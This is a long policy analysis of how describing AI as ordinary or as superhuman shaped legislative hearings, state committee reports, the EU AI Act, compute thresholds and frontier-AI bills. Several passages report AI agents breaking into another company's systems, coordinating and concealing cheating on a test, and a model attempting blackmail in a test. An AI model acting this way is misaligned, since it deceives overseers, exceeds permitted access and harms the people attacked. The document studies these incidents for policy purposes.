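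Researchers could also email the same descriptions to state legislative offices and offer them draft bills on containment, incident reporting and licensing. Asking for a draft takes more commitment than clicking on a link, and the choice of draft would show what kind of rule each description encourages. With 7,300 offices split into five groups, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points if one office in ten normally asked for a draft. If offices that saw only the phrase "normal technology" asked for fewer drafts than the control group, while offices that read the full account asked for more, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a good reason to keep their argument but give it a different name.

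## What legislators and governments were told, and what they did

Members of Congress have heard both descriptions of AI since 2023, often from people with money or careers at stake. Transcripts and written statements show that how a witness described AI did little to predict what they wanted the government to do about it. Some who called AI a tool asked for licensing, and some who feared superhuman machines asked for better defences.

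### From licensing to "disastrous"

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticises the industry. Altman proposed an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke their licences. He warned that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". But he also told the senators to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as "a tool, not a creature", according to the rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023) as *Transcript*. He made the best-known request for AI licensing because of what more capable systems might do later, while describing his company's existing product as under human control.

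Fortune (2023) reported that Montgomery asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself. Treating AI as ordinary technology leads most readily to this remedy. Each proposal also suited the company behind it. OpenAI was building the most capable models, and licensing tends to protect firms that already hold a licence. IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses, and rules on use would put much of the burden on those customers.

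Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard three witnesses who expected far more from AI (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks, and he asked for mandatory testing and auditing of new models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thought that human-level systems might be only years away. His proposals included research on protecting society from rogue AI, because he thought no regulation would be perfect. Such research is a resilience measure, although Bengio proposed it because of the prospect of superhuman machines.

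The third witness, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, described AI in the most radical terms. Russell (2023) wrote in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that his research was about how people could keep power "forever" over entities that would eventually become more powerful than they are. Yet some of his requests were modest, such as a right to know whether one is talking to a machine. He also wanted a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, when AI agents broke into another company's computers, lawmakers were still only proposing a kill switch.

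Altman's position had changed by May 2025, when he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senators were now more interested in building AI than in restraining it, and he told them that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a government could license developers without approving every model. But Altman had probably not concluded that AI was less powerful than he had thought, because OpenAI's systems had become much more capable in those two years. The political change was clearer, as Republicans had won the White House and the Senate and wanted fewer rules.

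### What the state committees wrote

While Congress held hearings, the number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). Many states first set up a committee to study the subject. *Regulating AI* identified committees in 31 states and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published, nearly all between 2023 and 2025. These reports are useful because they show officials' reasoning at length before they settle on a bill.

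The committees generally described AI as transformative and its dangers as fixable by regulation. Illinois's task force compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, while Massachusetts's compared it to the space race. Fifteen of the 18 gave responsible governance as a reason for their work, and eleven gave economic growth. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. They found that the committees consistently gave more attention to benefits and mentioned no risks in agriculture.

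The researchers also compared the risks the committees mentioned with a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 research documents. For some of the main risks, the table shows the share of committees and the share of documents that mentioned each one.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
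| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |

The comparison exaggerates some of the gaps, because the catalogue draws on documents written to classify AI's risks, while some committees had only a few pages to cover everything from farming to schools. But a report counted as covering a risk even if it mentioned the risk only once, and none of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The committees finished writing before the incidents of 2026, which might have led many of them to add this risk.

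Most of the reports are older than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, so the committees reached something like the ordinary-technology description without it. They also left out important parts of that description. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for shocks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but only about three committees mentioned such dangers. (The share is 13% in the paper's text and 16% in its table, and only the table's figure fits a count out of 18.) Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that people can steer technology, while many of the committees treated AI's spread as unavoidable. New Jersey's committee warned state agencies against waiting to adopt generative AI because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". This comes close to what Watters fears the word "normal" will encourage, although New Jersey's officials reached their view without the word.

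Committees recommended mild remedies, such as teaching people about AI, assessing the risks of important systems and keeping a human involved in decisions. Several mainly recommended more study. Connecticut's working group wanted a permanent advisory committee, and Vermont's task force, which reported in 2020, advised against new AI regulations for the time being. The committees hardly mentioned slowing or refusing adoption. The choice of advisers may partly explain this. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups.

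It is hard to tell what the reports led to. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research that found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. A committee might persuade legislators to act, but legislators who already want a law are also more likely to set up a committee.

### Congress before the break-in

Members of Congress were less calm than the state committees. In June 2025, Asad Ramzanali testified before a House subcommittee at a hearing on "AI in the Everyday" (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2025). Later that month, at a House hearing on why America should lead China in AI, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". A Republican, Neal Dunn, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quotes an observer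 who thought Congress had never discussed highly capable AI so seriously. Still, the hearing's official subject, competition with China, is usually cited as a reason to move faster.

In January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended the administration's AI strategy before the House Science Committee. He asked Congress for a single federal standard instead of a patchwork of state ones, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*. Democrats attacked the administration's campaign against AI regulation in the states and abroad, according to Lima-Strong (2026), who published the hearing's *Transcript*. The argument was mostly about who should write the rules. Someone who expects superintelligence could take either side, depending on whether they thought Washington or the states were more likely to act.

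Individual legislators also mixed the two descriptions. At a House roundtable in April, one member worried that federal employees were giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked whether to ban AI-generated pornography of real people, and a third feared that a model might stop the American military from using lethal force because it considered the action immoral. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) said the conversation turned "toward the existential". Legislators at such a meeting can discuss all of these concerns without deciding what kind of technology AI is.

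Two witnesses at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June disagreed more sharply. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called AI a historic opportunity "even in the broadest terms of human history". In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) recommended export controls, a nonproliferation measure, but his aim was to preserve America's lead over China. Sarah Myers West (2026) of the AI Now Institute testified that the AI industry endangers the economy and the public whether or not there is an AI bubble. Her argument doesn't require AI to be especially powerful. Neither witness's testimony fits into the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project, and neither does much of what Congress hears about AI.

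### One break-in and many readings

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents, some 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board, and roughly 700 had taken part in the break-in. The agents had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test. People with very different views of AI soon offered explanations of the incident.

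Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had expected such an incident for years and that the best scientists still did not know how to prevent one. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods of control would have stopped the break-in. Both claims can be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly talking about containment and Toner about the deeper problem of building agents that never try to get out. A company could keep a particular group of agents inside a particular test without having solved that problem.

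Toner's remedies come from ordinary industries. Government examiners work inside banks, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens follow containment rules, though neither kind of danger begins when a product goes on sale. Toner wants similar oversight of what AI companies do with unreleased models. A first step could be to run the existing pre-release tests every quarter on a company's best model. Her proposal addresses the weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's original account, which located most risk in deployment. It also shows that someone can regard control of AI as an unsolved scientific problem and still favor regulating AI companies much as governments regulate banks.

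The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compared the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A coding mistake made it overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The defenders, largely strangers to one another, improvised a response overnight. Their experience led to the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers, but a wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. The article therefore called for institutions that can respond to escaped agents, and warned that banning whole categories of experiment could hold back progress without making anyone safer.

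"Normal" has a different meaning here than in "AI as normal technology". The sociologist Charles Perrow coined "normal accident" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to describe failures that complicated systems will produce even when managed flawlessly. He concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation's article accepts that accidents are inevitable but concludes that society can choose to live with them and learn from each one. That works for accidents like the Morris worm, which people could survive and study. If one accident in a series could be catastrophic, Perrow's conclusion looks better. The article also acknowledges that America doesn't have another two decades to build its defences, which makes it more urgent than its title suggests.

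Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* responds to three arguments its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had met online from people who refused to be worried: that the break-in was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, and that the models were only imitating stories in their training data. The column replies that OpenAI lost control of its models for days, and that a company under attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is conscious. This is persuasive against the marketing theory, since few companies would invite a police investigation for publicity. The column also cites OpenAI's own safety framework, under which the company will halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't respond when Platformer asked whether the new model qualified.

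But some critics who refuse to call the agents rogue still want people to take the break-in seriously, as a corporate failure. Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected to a popular account of the agents as a "civilization" whose members made sacrifices for one another. She complained that such language excuses OpenAI, which had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, added that OpenAI benefits when people see the incidents as the inevitable result of more powerful AI, because this makes the company look like a reluctant steward.

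These critics and Platformer both hold OpenAI responsible for its models, so they agree on more than their tone implies. They disagree about how much the models' behaviour matters once the company's negligence is clear. That question matters a good deal for policy, because a fine might be enough to make the next company careful if negligence alone explains the loss of control, but the government also needs research and outside supervision if careful companies would have lost control too.

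Interest groups also used the break-in to support their positions. Within a week of the disclosure, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for defence, partly because Hugging Face had relied on an open-weight model during the attack. Platformer called the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. Others saw the break-in as a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). Hardly anyone seems to have changed their preferred policy because of the break-in. Toner had already told a Senate committee in 2024 that Washington did not grasp what AI companies were trying to build, and Nvidia already had a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

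### The Senate hearing on rogue AI

By 23 July, two days after the disclosure, lawmakers had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties had also proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for 16 September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others.

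The main public hearing was on 30 September. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, called it "Rogue AI". Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined to attend. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, gave the senators the full case for treating advanced AI as a break from earlier technology. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said people would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was happening.

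Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency, since OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one incident and to spend only six days on its premises. He also wanted computing power moved away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to something like 10%. Anyone alarmed by the break-in could support more transparency, but the limit on computing power will appeal mainly to people who expect AI to improve itself. One advantage of the limit is that outsiders could check it, at least in principle, by seeing whether progress towards automated research slowed down.

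Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, also expected automated AI researchers, perhaps within two years. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, including the period before release that Toner had worried about. He also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. When a senator asked how far AI was from reasoning in ways people could not interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen it.

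Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment from hackers, described something much closer to an ordinary technology. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" rather than inventing new ways to attack industrial systems. In his example, an AI system helped an attacker try thousands of passwords on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. That defence worked without anyone controlling the AI model, but Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. He wanted better sharing of threat information and a clear federal contact for operators under attack.

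The senators seemed more divided over China than over what AI is. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if America did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government which tightly restricts the internet would tolerate rogue AI agents. Hawley was more interested in making companies pay for the damage, and the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to clarify the law on liability. A senator could accept everything Kokotajlo said about the danger and still oppose a slowdown because of China, or think he was exaggerating and still support a strict rule on the grounds that companies should pay for the damage they cause.

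### A voluntary accord and a new name

The White House had already chosen its response by 29 September, the day before the hearing, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", has "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) noted that the accord is voluntary, though it mentions the possibility of future laws.

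In early December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reviews by company boards also have January deadlines, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The first deadline is still weeks away, so nobody can yet say whether the audits will be any good. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, which is presumably why the House bill would have the government accredit auditors.

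Amodei asked for compulsory audits in 2023. Three years later he signed an accord on voluntary audits and told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. They could disagree about the accord because it barely specifies what happens if a company breaks it.

Trump signed the order renaming AI "super intelligence" on the same day as the accord, and asked Congress to put the new name into law. The order changed the technology's name but not its legal definition, which is rare, and the policies around it were mild. At the start of the month, the administration had persuaded the G20 to endorse non-binding principles that favour separate rules for each sector and discourage new AI regulators, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). These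 are roughly the policies one would expect from a government that considered AI an ordinary technology and saw no need to prepare for it.

The episode tests only a change of label over about two months, so descriptions may still matter. The new name came without the claims that make the discontinuity framing alarming, such as AI improving itself and escaping control. Trump uses the term for a prize to be won, and an official who learns it from him may become more eager to beat China but no more worried about safety.

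### Why the record cannot show what caused what

The White House began to change its approach before the break-in, so neither the break-in nor the arguments about it started the change. Toner wrote in July that the White House had been abandoning its hands-off policy over the previous few months, and that it was in effect requiring safety tests before companies released their best models. She connected this to AI's growing ability to help human hackers. In early June, Trump had signed an executive order with instructions for the Treasury, Homeland Security and War departments. Ogles, the chairman of a House subcommittee, mentioned the order in opening a hearing on AI and cybersecurity.

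September is no easier to interpret, because so much happened that month. Besides the letters to OpenAI and the Senate briefing, there was the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha says that resignation and the Hugging Face break-in triggered a month in which safety dominated the debate. On the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. The hearing on rogue AI took place the next day, so Kokotajlo's testimony can't have produced the accord, although senators' private complaints might have.

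People also choose descriptions to suit what they already want. The week Anthropic signed the accord, its leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company has legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus and commercial reasons to sound powerful. If a description and a policy both follow from someone's interests, they will appear together even if neither affects the other. Hawley likewise chose the title "Rogue AI" for his hearing before any witnesses spoke, so their testimony may be better evidence of what he already believed than of what persuaded him.

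Party loyalty makes it even harder to judge how the descriptions affected policy. The change between Altman's two appearances coincided with a change of president, and no one can know what would have happened in 2025 with the same witnesses and a different election result. The two descriptions also don't divide along party lines. Hawley and Sacks are on the same side politically but wanted very different things from AI companies.

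The record does rule out the simplest theory, in which calling AI ordinary always produces weak rules and calling it superhuman always produces strict ones. Finding a smaller effect would take evidence from inside legislatures, such as successive drafts of a bill. The July bills would be a good place to start, because their sponsors announced them within two days of OpenAI's disclosure and so had probably written much of the text beforehand. If earlier drafts contained the same powers, the break-in affected when the sponsors acted but not what they wanted. If the sponsors added the power to halt a model only after reading about rogue agents, it would be reasonable to think the description changed the bill.

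## How each description shapes regulation

Lawmakers drafting an AI law must decide what it covers, when its duties begin and who enforces them. If AI is an ordinary technology, most of its risk depends on what people use it for. A law built on this view covers particular uses, such as sorting job applications or steering a car, and its duties begin when someone starts using a system. The agencies that already oversee employers and carmakers can enforce it. If AI may soon exceed human abilities, a model can be dangerous before anyone has found a use for it. A law built on that view covers the developer, begins during training, and gives one expert body the power to stop a project.

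Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that lawmakers borrow these designs from technologies they already know. Comparing AI to electricity or steam power leads to separate rules for each application, while comparing it to aircraft or nuclear plants leads to testing before deployment. They call the result an incoherent patchwork, and want the law to treat some advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. But a mixture of rules can be coherent. Governments set crash standards for the company that builds a car, license the person who drives it and make the owner insure it, and these rules don't conflict. Their stronger objection is that rules on applications take effect after the developer has settled what a model can do, when changing it is hardest.

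Among advocates, the link between how they describe AI and how they want it regulated is fairly clear. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, wants a coordinated international effort to halt or strictly control AI. The investor Marc Andreessen wants no regulation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute wants attention to present harms. However, three texts by committed advocates can't show how legislators think. Descriptions also don't match neatly with rules, because Andreessen expects AI to transform civilisation but still opposes regulating it.

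### Railroad rules for cloud computing

Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator offers the most concrete set of regulatory tools for AI as an ordinary technology. In a May 2025 talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025), he adopted Narayanan and Kapoor's description. He divides the AI industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications), looks for present problems in each, and applies remedies that have worked before.

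Ramzanali thinks policymakers pay too much attention to chips and deepfakes and too little to the cloud, where companies rent out the computing power that AI needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of that market. They also design chips, build models and invest in other AI companies. He says cloud companies already favor firms they have invested in over startups when they allocate computing resources.

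His precedent is the American railroad industry. He compares coal to chips, railroads to the cloud, steel mills to models and mass-produced goods to applications. At the start of the twentieth century, he says, railroad companies had 90% of the coal market, and states and then Congress passed laws against discriminatory pricing. He suggests three similar tools for the cloud. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to combine or switch between providers. Non-discrimination rules would stop a provider from favouring its own partners. Structural separation, the strictest of the three, would forbid a company from owning businesses in two layers, such as a cloud service and a model developer.

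The railroad comparison supports stricter regulation than the word "normal" suggests. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, mainly to regulate railroads. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from hauling most goods they had produced themselves, a form of structural separation. Someone who thinks AI resembles the railroads could therefore support a new AI regulator, and even the break-up of some of the world's largest companies.

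Ramzanali's tools would reduce the concentration of power, a serious harm in its own right, but would do little about an agent that escapes from a test. A badly written non-discrimination rule might even force a cloud company to keep serving a customer whose agents were attacking other people's computers. More competition would probably also increase the number of companies able to train frontier models, which anyone who fears a race to superintelligence would consider dangerous.

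Alexander Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration before he went to Harvard, asks in his interview with Farrar why governments should treat AI differently from other products when they consider its usefulness and harms. He wants policymakers to say what the technology should be for, then set incentives and hold companies accountable. He says catastrophic risk "warrants serious attention", but he thinks that frontier models get a disproportionate share of attention and that most people will encounter AI in areas such as finance, health care and employment.

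Pascal thinks governments should regulate AI now despite this, even if the rules are imperfect. He cites the Collingridge dilemma: early on, nobody knows how to regulate a technology, and later it is too entrenched to change. He says governments waited too long with social media. He also hopes that the Hugging Face break-in was a wake-up call, and his centre is studying how to limit harm from powerful rogue agents. That concern is hard to reconcile with treating AI like other products, since no other product breaks into a company's computers on its own initiative. He would presumably reply that holding developers accountable covers this case too, but product rules usually apply to things a company has sold, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing.

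### Rules for the model itself

Describing advanced AI as a discontinuity leads to policy tools that apply earlier, such as licensing, predeployment testing and compute thresholds. Compute thresholds determine which developers a law covers before anyone knows what their models can do. This description also leads to incident reporting, which people who describe AI as ordinary technology support too.

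The FRONTIER Act, a House bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, combines several of them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill would cover anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each model they release, and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Companies with revenues above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and be audited yearly. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed outside verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time.

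The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require a licence to train or release a model. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, which would meet much of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to emergency measures that bypass the normal process of government.

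But under the revenue test, a company that spent $3 billion on automating AI research and sold nothing would fall below the $50 million revenue threshold. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, an audit, or a published report on a model it never released. That gap should trouble anyone who expects a discontinuity. The AI Futures Project worries most about this kind of company, which uses its best models mainly to build better ones.

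The outside verifiers would also have the very difficult job of judging whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Both camps accept that this risk is very hard to estimate. Verifiers who can't make the comparison will probably check whether the developer followed its own procedures, which is useful but much less than the bill would require.

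In the United States, government testing of AI models before release is still voluntary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the June 2026 executive order as setting up a voluntary framework under which some developers share models with the government before release, so that it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks.

### Two designs in one European law

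The European Union's AI Act contains both designs. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by the risk of their uses. The Council and the Parliament then added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament research note on the law's timetable.

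The rules on uses borrow heavily from product safety law. They ban some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in schools. High-risk uses are the next tier, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can have a loan. Companies may offer these systems but must meet detailed safety requirements. Most other AI is subject to light requirements or none.

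The rules on models apply regardless of how a model is used. A developer of one of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any "systemic risk" and report serious incidents. Systemic risk includes loss of control over the model, as Verdict explains, so European law already covers the discontinuity camp's central fear. A company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, which can be well before release. Under the Act, national authorities supervise most uses, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

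In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the model rules. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table combines the law's changes with the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Part of the AI Act | What it regulates | Position in December 2026 |
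|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Uses | In force since February 2025, with a ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images added on 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content | Uses | In force since August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Models | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026, but models already on the market have until August 2027 |
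| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Uses | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Uses | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The EU has therefore put its capability-based rules into effect before its most demanding use-based ones, partly because technical standards are missing. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to spell out what the high-risk requirements mean in practice. According to the European Parliament note, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and relies instead on a code of practice that most of the relevant companies have signed.

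Use-based regulation is hard to put into practice. A rule on frontier models affects a handful of companies, which officials can contact directly, whereas a rule on high-risk uses has to work for exam scoring, credit decisions and surgical robots, and for thousands of firms with little AI expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that regulators can intervene at many points in deployment, but someone has to write a usable rule for each one.

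The delay was also partly political. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) writes that officials presented the Omnibus as simplification that would protect European competitiveness. She considers the high-risk rules excessive and criticizes the EU for postponing them without fixing them. Until December 2027, a company can sell CV-sorting software without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though laws against discrimination still apply.

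Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. But according to a Commission notice, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers only if those fail. After four months, it is too early to tell whether companies will take the threat of these powers seriously.

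### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and both thresholds apply to the total used in training.

Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model by multiplying three numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the tokens of text it trains on (a token is a word or part of one), and six. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

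$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's. The same company could therefore have to evaluate the model for systemic risk in Brussels while owing California nothing for it. To reach 10²⁶ operations, it would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

California's higher threshold excludes models of this size, even if they are very good at hacking. The EU's lower threshold would cover this one but still excludes others. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters but use only 32 billion per token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. A small model trained on a larger model's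 answers can fall further below the threshold and still gain many of the larger model's abilities.

Both thresholds also leave out what happens after training. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies together. OpenAI started about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but the training total would have been the same if it had started one. The total is also the same whether a model is writing advertisements or running a water utility, and on the ordinary-technology view, how a model is used matters most.

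A threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10²⁵ operations, including some that are far behind the frontier. Better training methods, meanwhile, make it possible to produce dangerous abilities with smaller training runs. A fixed number can therefore become too strict for some models and too lax for others. The EU handles this better than most, since a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its threshold but apparently not lower it, which is hard to justify if dangerous models are getting cheaper to train.

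Thresholds are a poor way to decide which models are safe, but they are still useful for deciding who has to test a model. A developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross one, and it would be wasteful to make every university laboratory test its models for bioweapons knowledge.

### From SB 1047 to the transparency laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were deployed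 in high-risk settings or used for critical decisions. He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom complained that the earlier bill applied regardless of where people deploy a model, which is the ordinary-technology argument for regulating uses. A year later, however, he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the earlier bill and also applies regardless of where people deploy the model. The main difference is that it places much lighter duties on companies. With those lighter duties, Newsom accepted nearly the same design he had said he objected to.

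California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the law protects employees who reveal dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeated ones. New York also requires large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state. Neither law requires a licence or gives officials a general power to block a release.

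The Illinois legislature has passed a third bill of this kind, SB 315, which adds independent audits. Audits would fix a weakness in the other two, since a company that writes its own safety framework and reports on its own compliance can make both look good.

The state laws also define incidents narrowly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they separately cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so California might have been entitled to a report mainly because the agents had tried to hide their cheating. The FRONTIER Act would count loss of control as a critical incident even without harm, which is better because a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

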